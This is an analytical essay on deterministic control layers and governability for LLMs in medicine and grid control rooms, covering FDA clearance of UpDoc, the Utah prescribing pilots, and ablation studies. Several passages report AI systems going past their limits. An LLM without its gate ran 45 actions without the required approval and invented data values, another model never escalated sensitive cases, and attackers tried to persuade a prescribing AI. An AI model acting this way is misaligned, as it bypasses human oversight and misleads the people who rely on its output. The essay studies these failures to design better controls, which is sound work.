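- **Methods of entering data**, such as a link to Apple's health software or a new glucose monitor.

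Before release, an updated version must pass every automated test, and clinical experts must review it. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. Every change must also "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic without altering core clinical decision-making".

This condition is the clearest requirement for determinism among the American medical clearances described here, but it applies to only one product, and only to changes that UpDoc makes without asking the FDA again. The company could still apply for clearance of a different design, and another manufacturer could propose a different plan.

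A change can also meet the condition and still be unsafe. Doubling the highest dose a clinician can enter would leave the dosing logic deterministic, so the clinical experts would have to notice the danger.

The published categories don't mention replacing a language model. If the Conversation Service contains one, UpDoc would have to assess whether a replacement could significantly affect safety. If it could, the clearance letter requires a new application. The plan covers translated instructions and screens, but it does not clearly cover understanding a patient who reports a reading in another language, such as Mandarin.

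### Whether the cleared product contains an LLM

In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for the first medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models". But neither FDA's decision summary nor the company's summary from December mentions a language model. In September, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. It quoted Grace Davis Jamison, a US health department spokesperson, as writing that FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. The article also quoted UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, but did not mention the company's clearance.

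The conflict has several possible explanations. The version that FDA cleared may have used older speech software, with an LLM added later. Innolitics suggested in June that the announcement might refer to a newer clearance that FDA had not yet published. The product may also have included the LLM from the start, and FDA may have classified the product by its dose calculator and not counted it as a generative AI device. Or the spokesperson may have been wrong.

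The law firm Steptoe treats the December clearance and the June announcement as being about the same product, in which a locked algorithm sets the dose and a language model handles the conversation. Innolitics infers a similar design from UpDoc's patents and cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used GPT-4 and several Google models. These readings are reasonable, but they don't show which language model, if any, was in the version the FDA reviewed.

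Eight months after UpDoc was cleared by comparison with an older device, FDA expressed doubts in its discussion paper about using that route for generative AI. This makes the history odder, though it would be easier to understand if the cleared version had no LLM, or if the reviewers regarded conversation as just another way to enter data.

FDA's record shows that the agency cleared an insulin calculator with conversational data entry and fixed dosing rules without a clinical study. UpDoc's announcement shows what the company claims about its technology, and Jamison's email shows the health department's position in September. UpDoc is therefore a strong precedent for deterministic dosing behind a conversational interface, but a weaker one for using an LLM in that interface. A hospital considering the product could ask which model and version it uses and whether the December clearance covers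 that version.

Lawyers have nonetheless drawn design advice from the case. According to DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026), the Nixon Law Group thinks separating the LLM's interface from the clinical engine makes a product easier to validate. Innolitics suggests that UpDoc probably avoided De Novo review, FDA's route for new kinds of device, because its use was narrow and well controlled. Both ideas are plausible, but FDA has not given that reason for avoiding De Novo review, and we can't tell from a single clearance what would have happened to a different design.

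### The earlier insulin trial

UpDoc's announcement also cites a clinical trial that its founders led at Stanford. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust once-daily, long-acting insulin. They randomly assigned 16 to a program on an Amazon smart speaker and 16 to usual care, and followed both groups for eight weeks between 2021 and 2022.

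In the speaker group, each patient's clinician first chose a dosing protocol through a web portal. Each day, the patient spent about two minutes telling the speaker their morning glucose and recent insulin use, and the program gave them the dose to take next.

| Outcome | Speaker group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reach the glucose target | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with controlled glucose by week eight | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
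| Average change in morning glucose | Down 45.9 mg/dL | Up 23.0 mg/dL |
| Adherence to insulin, from patients' logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

Nayak and colleagues describe the program as "rules based and deterministic", with Amazon's Alexa providing the conversation. It did not use an LLM. They had finished building and testing it by February 2021, and they mention LLMs only as a recent advance that might make later products more engaging.

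The trial is therefore evidence about fixed dosing rules combined with daily check-ins. The most likely explanation for the result is that the rules adjusted doses far more often than clinicians who saw each patient about once in the eight weeks. No group used the same rules through an ordinary app, so the trial can't show whether speech helped. Nayak and colleagues warn that patients reported most of the data themselves, that many logs in the usual-care group were incomplete, and that the worsening in that group may exaggerate the benefit.

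Nobody had severe low blood sugar, which is reassuring, but only 16 patients used the program, so the true risk over eight weeks could still have been as high as about one in six.

Clinicians chose every protocol at the start and revised the protocols for 4 of the 16 patients during the trial, usually by changing the glucose target or the maximum dose. The program couldn't change the limits it worked within, but clinicians could when a patient needed something different.

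### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to change how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, if the agency that regulates the industry consents (*Frequently Asked Questions*). The state calls this "regulatory mitigation", and it does not amount to a finding that the product is safe. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla Health* (2026) expressly denies that the state endorses or approves the company's use of AI. The agreement also leaves federal law in place, so it can't replace FDA clearance where a product needs it.

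The first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled or addictive drugs. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI.

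Nolla's pilot, which began in October, goes further because its AI issues first prescriptions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes an AI platform, which may not be an LLM, that evaluates symptoms and recommends medication. The pilot covers only acne, and the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

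| System | What the fixed limits do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Compute each dose, restrict changes and lock when a symptom is not in the plan | Clinicians write each plan and review exceptions |
| Doctronic, first phase | Exclude new medicines, controlled drugs and changes of treatment | A clinician authorises every renewal |
| Nolla, first 100 patients | Restrict the choice to listed acne treatments | A physician approves every prescription |
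| Nolla, patients 101 to 500 | The same | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards |
| Nolla, later patients | The same | A physician checks a weekly sample |

### What the limits and the reviewers each contributed

UpDoc relies more on fixed rules than either Utah pilot. A clinician's judgement goes into the plan, but no one approves each new dose, so the rules have to be right every time. In Utah, the limits only narrow the options, and the AI still makes a clinical choice within them. Nolla's list can stop the AI from prescribing an opioid, but it can't determine whether a patient's spots are acne, whereas a physician who looks at the case might.

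Nolla's limits therefore mainly reduce how serious a mistake can be, while physicians reduce how many mistakes reach patients. Physicians can do less as the pilot proceeds. They can stop a wrong prescription for the first 100 patients but can only correct it for the next 400, and after that they will not see most of the mistakes.

Reviewing the first 500 patients is enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 60% chance that the review would include no such mistakes. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because the drug list keeps most mistakes minor. It would be far too little review for insulin, where one bad dose can kill. The drug list therefore makes the lighter review reasonable, even if it never blocks a prescription. It does not remove every hazard, since some topical acne treatments are unsuitable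 during pregnancy.

About three months after Doctronic's pilot launched, the state reported no serious safety incidents, but a clinician was still authorising every request, so this record is little evidence of how well the system's limits work alone. The limits probably mattered more against deliberate misuse. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, and the state pointed to "hard stops" that prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. Such a block should hold even when someone has persuaded the AI to agree.

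Doctors still objected to the pilot. In an April letter, members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending it immediately and complained that the state had not consulted them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board argued that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This is a good objection to relying on the limits, because the rule against changing treatment prevents harmful changes but also stops the system from making necessary ones, so someone else has to notice when a medicine no longer works. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should depend on access to the patient's health record, which might show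 that a medicine has stopped working.

The state refused to suspend the pilot, saying that physicians were still reviewing each renewal, according to News From The States. It could have cited the pilot's fixed exclusions, but it relied on physician review to justify continuing. It won't be able to make that argument once the pilot stops requiring approval for every request. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warns that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous", and the American College of Physicians (2026) has urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

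Before clinician approval becomes optional, the state can measure how often clinicians catch a problem. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, but overall agreement is a poor measure for renewals. If physicians would refuse one request in 100, a program that approved everything would also agree with them 99% of the time. Doctronic's agreement sensibly requires monthly reports with separate agreement rates for the renewals the AI accepts and those it denies.

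The most informative cases are renewals that the fixed limits allowed but a clinician refused, because they would go through if no clinician reviewed them. Doctronic has given the state an analysis of its disagreements with clinicians, which rates none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings would be more convincing if clinicians with no tie to the company reached the same ones.

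## Governability and how it has been measured

Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians 99% of the time is about accuracy. A safety officer also needs to know whether a system ever does something it isn't permitted to do. Researchers have begun to measure this separately and call it governability.

### What the word means

Governability is the degree to which an agent's permitted decisions stay within limits set from outside it. Pacella and colleagues contrast it with capability, which is what an agent can perceive, plan or carry out. It also differs from accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and from alignment, the model's own tendency to do what people want. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) defines a "governability gap" as the lack of mechanisms around the model that prevent, detect and recover from misbehaviour, however well aligned the model is. In many multi-agent systems,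 for example, one agent is instructed to review another's work, but nothing stops the agent under review from calling a destructive tool directly.

An assistant can follow every rule and still give a wrong answer. In one of the Greek control-room tasks, the LLM should have retrieved the day-ahead wind forecast but took the figures from the solar column. The tool was permitted, nothing needed approval, and the numbers came from the database. An operator who missed the label would have planned around the wrong forecast. Conversely, an assistant with no approval gate can run the simulation the operator asked for and report the result correctly, but still have acted without permission.

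In medicine, it also matters whether a wrong answer is dangerous. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* tested models on abnormal cervical screening results. When the prompt directed Gemini 3 Flash to the guideline, it avoided unsafe major errors in 98.9% of cases and matched the reference answer exactly in 93.9%. A control layer that blocked only the dangerous answers would therefore have let most of the wrong ones through.

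Other papers use "governability" differently. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) treats it as a property of the model: whether its errors give a warning signal early enough for someone to intervene, and whether the correction then works. The paper argues that no guardrail or filter will catch an error that produces no signal. That claim is too strong for the controls described here, because the floor rule calculates its limit from the case record and needs no signal from the LLM, but it is a fair description of errors within the limits, such as the solar figures. In the older US defence usage, according to *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), governability means that developers or deployers can control a model and disengage it if necessary. A system with a reliable off switch could satisfy that definition and still repeatedly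 break its operator's rules.

### The Greek control-room study

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks in ten categories, including reading measurements, simulating the network, handling missing data, and coping with malformed or adversarial requests. Their main model was Mistral-Nemo, a small open model with 12 billion parameters. They ran every task five times, for 590 runs in total, and scored each run against the audit trail, ignoring what the LLM said it had done.

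The layer's four rules cover permitted tools, the step budget, operator approval and the origin of numbers. They were treated as invariants, meaning they must hold on every run, and all four held in all 590 runs. In the 310 runs where the choice of tool and inputs was scored, the LLM got both right 96.5% of the time. The assistant completed its task in 93.7% of all runs. That figure counts five answers as failures because they were too ambiguous for automatic scoring. When two of the researchers judged those answers by hand, the completion rate rose to 94.4%.

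In 11 of the 32 clear failures, the LLM chose the wrong tool or the wrong input, such as a neighbouring hour. In seven, it listed the wrong table names at the end of a two-step task. In three, the operator had asked about losing two power lines and the LLM proposed a simulation with only one. The approval gate correctly held those three proposals. But software played the operator in these tests and approved proposals automatically, so the tests could not show whether a person would have noticed the missing line.

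In a second experiment, the researchers ran the tasks three times with each of four models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%. The smallest model did best, probably because the researchers had developed the prompt with it. The rules again held every time, and they also held when the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7, although correct tool selection fell from 96.8% to 91.9%. This is good evidence that compliance in this design doesn't depend on which model the company rents.

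### How much a clean record proves

Mylonas and colleagues report a 95% lower bound of 99.8% for compliance over the 1,416 runs. The calculation is short. Suppose each run has the same probability *p* of breaking a rule and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so 1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

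With *n* = 1,416, the compliance rate 1 − *p* is 99.79%. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which also gave the figure for the level switch in the tank example. With 1,416 runs, it gives 0.21%, or one violation in about 470 runs. In a control room that made 100 requests a day, a violation about every five days would still be consistent with this record.

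The bound is weaker for individual rules that applied to only some of the runs. Only 180 runs tested the approval process, the rule a safety officer is likely to care about most, so its bound is 98.35%, which allows for about one failure in 60 runs.

A bigger problem is that the runs are not independent. The 1,416 runs repeat the same 118 tasks, and because the researchers generated the tasks from templates, only 87 of the request texts are distinct. The main model ran at temperature zero, which usually makes repeated runs nearly identical. Counting each task once lowers the bound from 99.8% to 97.5%. The 180 approval runs come from 15 tasks, and 15 independent successes would support a bound of only 82%. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs of related tasks are not independent samples of live operation, and they limit the bounds to their fixed set of tasks.

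Counting each task once is probably too harsh, since four models attempted them. But the whole calculation is an odd way to judge a rule written in code. If the gate checks for a valid approval token before it runs a tool, a programmer can confirm this for all inputs, including untested ones, by reading the code. Tests are useful for finding routes around the gate that the programmer overlooked, and 100 new kinds of request would help with that far more than another 1,000 repeats.

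A system with no control layer can also complete a test without a safety failure. *IyàwóBench* (2026) tested six LLMs on written cases of fever in Nigerian primary care. Across 100 cases that needed immediate referral, none of the models recommended treating the patient on site (95% interval for avoiding this error, 96.4% to 100%). The paper suggests that the models may have recognised the emergencies, or may simply refer patients whenever they are unsure. To show that a control layer prevents failures, researchers have to compare the system's results with and without it.

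### The same assistant without its layer

Mylonas and colleagues did this with two versions. One kept the LLM and its tools but had no control layer. The other kept the layer but replaced the LLM with a simple program that matched words in the request to a tool. Each version attempted every task three times, for 354 runs.

| Measure | Full system | No control layer | No LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that executed an action without the required approval | 0 | 45 | 0 |
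| Answers in which every number had support | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Runs over the step budget | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Correct tool on routine tasks | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Success on routine tasks | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

Without the layer, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead without approval. The experiment's design made this almost inevitable, because without the gate any tool the LLM requests runs immediately, and the operator's message had usually asked for that tool. The result confirms that the gate was enforcing the approval requirement, but it doesn't show how often an LLM would go ahead after clear instructions to stop and ask.

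The fall to 39.2% of answers with supported numbers can't be attributed to any single protection, because the version without the layer lost several together, including the labels that stand in for numbers. In a separate test, the researchers removed only the two steps that summarise results for the LLM and check its answer. On 44 numerical tasks, run three times each, 93.2% of the answers were still fully supported. Even with the rest of the system in place, the LLM therefore misreported numbers in about one answer in 15, which is too many for a control room. The version without the layer behaved worst when data was missing, filling the gap with invented values in all 30 such runs.

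Removing other components one at a time had the expected effects. With no check on inputs, half of the 36 malformed requests got through. With no step budget, one run made 14 tool calls, and only 58% of the runs in that test stayed within five steps.

The version with no LLM kept every rule and succeeded on 77.4% of the 62 routine tasks. It failed on 14. Two were wind requests that its fixed vocabulary mapped to solar data. The other 12 all needed the same sequence of two tools, and the program could choose only one. If a programmer had added that sequence and the program had recognised the requests, it would have succeeded on 60 of the 62 tasks (96.8%), a higher rate than the LLM's.

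Requests built from templates suit a program that matches words, but the LLM may still be useful with real operators, who phrase things in ways no programmer anticipates. The study hardly tests this advantage, so it makes a much stronger case for the control layer than for the LLM.

### Routing new employees

The same question arises more sharply in the staff-access study by Pacella and colleagues, which used 166 profiles of new employees that a contact-centre company had invented and judged realistic. Company policy required human approval for 43 of them. The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with and without the floor rule, which prevents decisions less cautious than policy allows.

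| System | Cases needing approval that got it | Unnecessary approvals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 43 of 43 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 of 43 | 0 | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor | 43 of 43 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 of 43 | 10 | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 with the floor | 43 of 43 | 8 | 95.2% |

Recall is the share of cases needing approval that get it, and Qwen2.5 on its own had a recall of zero. Its accuracy of 74.1% still looks passable because 123 of the 166 employees didn't need approval. Doctronic's 99% has the same weakness. An accepting body that saw only the accuracy would not know that the model had failed in every case that needed approval, the one decision the body cared about.

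Qwen2.5 chose "enhanced" scrutiny, one level too low, for all 43 sensitive profiles. Pacella and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising a risk but not escalating it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found a related gap in medicine, where LLMs identified relevant guidelines more often than they followed them. The gap was wider for safety-critical recommendations.

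But the staff-access experiment can't show that the model ignored a rule it knew, because the researchers left the policy out of the prompt. They did this so that any improvement would come from the floor and not from better instructions. Qwen2.5 therefore had to guess the company's threshold from three labels, and "enhanced" is a reasonable guess. The experiment shows that an LLM can't be trusted to guess a local rule. To learn whether code enforces a rule better than a prompt does, researchers have to give the LLM the rule, as Ahn and Kim did with their investment briefings.

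Llama 3.1 made the opposite error and asked for approval too often. Without the floor, it sent all 43 sensitive profiles for approval, two of them only because its reply was invalid and the fallback took over. It also sent 10 profiles that didn't need approval. With the floor, it sent eight such profiles, but a floor can't make a decision less cautious, so the difference must be variation between runs. These unnecessary requests take up managers' time, and managers who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them.

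#### What the LLM adds when the rules already decide

The written rules scored perfectly because the correct answers came from the same policy. Recall with the floor was perfect for the same reason, and Pacella and colleagues state that neither result is independent evidence of accuracy. They also concede that a plain rule would be enough for the approval decision, but argue that companies are giving such decisions to LLM agents anyway and that the design leaves the LLM free to decide where policy doesn't.

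The results don't show that this freedom was useful. In one typical run with Qwen2.5, the floor overruled the LLM on 143 of 166 profiles, so the LLM could have affected the outcome for at most 23. No floor applied to the choice of role profile, where Qwen2.5 agreed with the company's rules about half the time and changed its answer between runs for about one employee in five. Some of those disagreements could have been improvements, but the study has no independent standard for judging them. On this evidence, a company should let the rules decide who needs approval and use the LLM to write the welcome email, which it already does in this system.

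Contact-centre staffing is neither health care nor critical infrastructure, but Pacella and colleagues hypothesise that the method could transfer to decisions such as triage priority.

### When the controller is wrong

In the staff-access study, the rule and the correct answer could never differ, whereas the rules in *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) only approximated the correct answers. The paper tested a system that answers questions about an organisation's policies, such as whether a proposed use of data is forbidden, allowed on conditions or in need of human review. A small Gemma model read the relevant policy passages and proposed a decision. In one version, a deterministic controller could then replace that decision based on the wording of the passages.

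Over 600 tasks, accuracy was 53.8% without the controller and 61.2% with it. The controller changed 401 decisions. It corrected 181 wrong ones, but also made 137 correct ones wrong and replaced 83 wrong decisions with different wrong ones.

All of the net gain came from 150 tasks about conflicts between policies, where accuracy rose from 40.7% to 100%. The correct answer to all of them was "needs review", so a program that always gave that answer would also have scored 100%. On risk classification, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 47.3%. Changes on the other two kinds of task were small enough to be due to chance. Excluding the conflict tasks, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%.

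Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that designers should use deterministic control selectively, for policies that a rule can express precisely, such as outright prohibitions. That seems right, and even the overall gain may be overstated, because they studied errors on these same 600 tasks while developing the controller. The policies were also invented or simplified, and a single expert supplied the correct answers.

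The controller made the system more governable in the sense that its written rules determined more of the decisions, but those rules were often wrong. A hospital that adopted such a controller because of the 61.2% figure would need to know which of its own questions resembled the conflict tasks.

### Clinical comparisons

A fair clinical test would compare an LLM alone, the same LLM with the guideline in its prompt, and the same LLM collecting facts for software that applies the guideline. Most studies leave out at least one of these, but two from October 2026 include all three.

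*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the work of a telephone triage nurse, who decides from a short note whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or care at home. Nurses follow published guidelines that list yes-or-no questions from the most urgent to the least. GPT-5.2 selects one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions from the note. Ordinary software then finds the first "yes" and returns the level of care attached to that question.

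*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied treatment planning with small open models. In its closest comparison, an LLM and a rule program each received the same facts about lung cancer patients and had to choose the matching treatment category.

| Task | LLM without the guideline's rules | Same LLM with the rules in its prompt | Software applies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
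| Telephone triage | 47% | 90% | 95% |
| Lung cancer treatment category | 38.3% | 59.5% | 79.9% |

In the triage study, the written guideline accounts for most of the improvement. Moving the final step into code added five percentage points and reduced the share of callers whose urgency the system underrated from 5% to 4%. It also made the system more consistent. Over ten runs of 50 cases, the full system was right every time on 47 cases, compared with 43 for the LLM with the guideline text. A hospital might value the code more for its record, which links each recommendation to a particular question and answer.

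The gap was much wider for lung cancer, where asking the model to reason step by step didn't help it choose the exact category. That could reflect a harder guideline or weaker models. When similar categories were grouped together, the LLM with step-by-step reasoning did as well as the rules, at 94.2%. The advantage of code also varied by test. On one set of multiple-choice questions from Lu and colleagues, rule execution beat the best LLM method by less than half a percentage point.

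Their most useful result for an assessor is that the same rules performed differently depending on the facts they received. In a related experiment, the rule program chose the treatment category in the clinicians' plans 67.0% of the time when the LLM filled in a structured record and software worked out the cancer stage. Agreement fell to 24.7% when the program had to rely on a free-text profile and the LLM's own guess at the stage. Even the full system, using these small models, found the exact stage in fewer than a third of cases.

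Neither study comes close to showing that a system is safe for patients. Janiszewski and colleagues used 566 cases that the guideline's own publisher had prepared, each to test one guideline question, and they acknowledge the circularity. On two sets of cases from other researchers, the triage system's accuracy was 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases contained too little information to triage without asking the caller questions. Real notes can also lack information, and the system treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent, so if a nurse forgets to record chest pain, the system proceeds as if there were none. The researchers are developing a version that can ask questions.

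#### A prompt called deterministic

A Mayo Clinic study has a more impressive result but is weaker evidence. In *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-based assistant recommend drugs and iron for anaemia in dialysis patients. With a loose prompt, the assistant followed the hospital's protocol in 96 of 300 simulated cases. With what they call deterministic logic, it followed the protocol in all 300 cases of a second set.

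The main change was a detailed prompt containing the protocol, along with a fixed answer format and temperature zero. The protocol was also the answer key. So the study compares an LLM that lacked detailed rules with one that had them, and ordinary software did not choose the dose in any version. If anything, the perfect score counts against the need for a deterministic layer, since an LLM apparently followed the rules from its prompt. But the six inputs were all simple values, such as a haemoglobin level, so a short program could apply the same protocol without an LLM.

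#### Calculators

The evidence for handing arithmetic to software is older and more consistent. Goodell and colleagues, in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, gave ChatGPT 48 kinds of medical calculation and found wrong answers in a third of trials. When they added calculators built for each task, the error rate fell from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models and from 88% to 16% for those based on Llama, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*. These models are old, and newer ones may make fewer arithmetic errors, but a validated calculator takes very little computing power to run.

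A person or an LLM still has to choose the right calculator. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 questions. The best of nine LLMs, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly 66.0% of the time, compared with an average of 79.5% for two people. The calculators can also be wrong. *AgentMD* describes an LLM that wrote more than 2,000 risk calculators from medical abstracts. A sample of 100 of them passed 91.6% of the tests.

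### Simulation and field evidence

All of these comparisons used written or simulated cases, and none of the clinical ones followed a patient. The Greek study used real past measurements from the grid, but no operator worked with the assistant and no decision depended on it.

Some field evidence exists, but it bears on other questions. Alibaba's operating figures had no control group, and the program in the Stanford insulin trial contained no LLM.

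*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, is the closest field test of an LLM. It found no evidence that the tool changed prescribing, including whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs from cases in which the LLM had raised its most serious alert. The panel rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those encounters and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' own decisions unjustified in 71.6%.

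The trial didn't compare the LLM with the same LLM behind a control layer, so it can't show what a layer would add. Clinicians in the trial often set aside advice that experts thought was sound, whereas the simulations score a system's output as if it were the final decision. A limit on what the software recommends would not have controlled what those clinicians did next.

Mylonas and colleagues plan to add human operators to their next study. The operators will work in a simulated control room with and without the assistant, and the researchers will measure their speed, their errors, their trust in the assistant, and whether they notice when an answer comes from the wrong source.

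## Is a deterministic layer necessary?

People who call the control layer necessary usually rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Where an error could kill someone or wreck a plant, an accepting body needs a limit on the worst the system can do, however good its average.
2. Nobody can yet establish such a limit for an LLM, either by inspecting it or by testing it at an affordable cost.
3. Engineers can establish one for a small piece of rule-following software that every consequential action must pass through.

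The conclusion is that such uses need a deterministic layer. Zhang (2026) argues bluntly in *Harness as an Asset* that nobody can deploy an AI system for designing cars or chemical reactors if it breaks a safety limit without anyone noticing, even rarely.

The conclusion goes a little further than the premises support, because other things can also limit the worst case. A one-way data link leaves the LLM with no route to the machinery, and a level switch can stop an overflow without any software. The argument shows at most that an LLM agent that can take consequential actions needs some simple barrier that engineers can check. Software is the natural choice when the limit depends on data, such as a patient's last dose. A person who approves every action can reduce the risk but can't guarantee a limit, since people sometimes approve the wrong thing.

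Whether engineers can bound the layer depends on its inputs, its rules and any routes around it, which the next section examines. The claims about worst-case limits and about testing are disputed even if the layer works perfectly.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Medicine doesn't demand worst-case limits from people, because nobody can state the worst thing a newly qualified doctor might do. Licensing boards rely instead on exams, supervised practice and the power to revoke a licence.

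Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a similar scheme for AI in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. As Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then work in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for defined tasks in that setting, renewable every year or two. In a related 2025 proposal by Bressman and colleagues, which Penn LDI also describes, a digital licensing board could put an AI on probation or suspend it. Both groups say that licensing would require new federal capabilities.

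*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports a similar argument from Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. They consider it infeasible to test every possible interaction before sale, and suggest overseeing clinical AI the way clinicians are overseen, through training, certification and lifelong assessment. In effect, they argue that clinical LLMs don't need guaranteed limits on their behavior, which they agree testing can't provide.

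The best reason to side with them is that insisting on a limit to how bad an error can be can itself do harm. Suppose doctors make a dangerous prescribing error once in 1,000 prescriptions and an LLM system makes one once in 5,000 (both figures are invented). A regulator who rejected the system because it had no such limit would be accepting eight extra dangerous errors in every 10,000 prescriptions. Rejecting the system may also leave some patients with no care at all. Bergman has in mind rural clinics that have lost most or all of their doctors.

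But the licensing proposals contain fixed limits too. In Bergman's example, the AI might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. Doctors keep to such limits partly because they could lose their licence, but that threat doesn't deter software. The simplest way to keep the AI within its limits is to give it a closed action set with no prescribing tool. Bressman's board could also order more guardrails for a system that drew complaints.

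Exams also reveal less about an LLM than about a person. A medical exam doesn't check whether candidates can read a label, because anyone who can pass the rest of it can do that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 LLMs on questions that most people find easy. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures. The researchers had chosen questions that made models fail, so only the order of difficulty can be compared between people and models. Even so, an exam for AI would have to include tasks that are too easy for a doctors' exam.

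Regulators can also scale the evidence to the risk, as FDA's discussion paper suggests. Besides comparing a device with a typical clinician, FDA might judge the clinician and device as a team, according to Digital Health Insights. Such a comparison is enough for a tool that lists approved asthma treatments for a doctor to consider. It is less convincing when one error can kill before anybody notices and a simple check would prevent it. In the prescribing example, a maximum dose written in code would block the system's largest overdoses while preserving its better average.

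It is therefore reasonable to demand a worst-case limit for a fairly small group of uses, in which an error would be severe and would take effect before anyone could correct it. One example is starting stroke treatment without a clinician. Most of the LLM tools now in hospitals and control rooms only inform or recommend, and good average performance may be enough for many of them.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

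Suppose an accepting body wants evidence that an agent makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 for a safety function. If the agent's true error rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.9999ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the body needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

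0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The rule of three gives almost the same answer, 30,000 trials. If the agent makes one error during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,400 trials, and with two errors to about 63,000. Even an agent that errs at half the permitted rate, on average once in 20,000 uses, would have only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 trials without an error.

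At two seconds each, roughly the time the Greek assistant's LLM takes to reply, the trials would take less than 17 hours to run. Judging the answers would take a clinician about 2,500 hours at five minutes each, more than a year of full-time work, and someone would have to repeat it for each new model version. In control rooms, though, a simulator can often check the result automatically. For medical devices, Lenz expects choosing the sample size and statistical analysis to be the main challenge in FDA's proposed clinical confirmation.

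Even 30,000 trials without a failure would bound only the average failure rate. If patients with some unusual combination of conditions made up 1 in 20,000 uses, the agent could get every one of them wrong and still meet the target. A low average also doesn't protect against an attacker, who searches for a rare input that makes the agent fail and then uses it repeatedly.

### Single-try and consistent accuracy

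Better models might make this testing burden less important, and *Humanity's First Exam* is a good check on how far they have come. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same reasoning. One original shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam.

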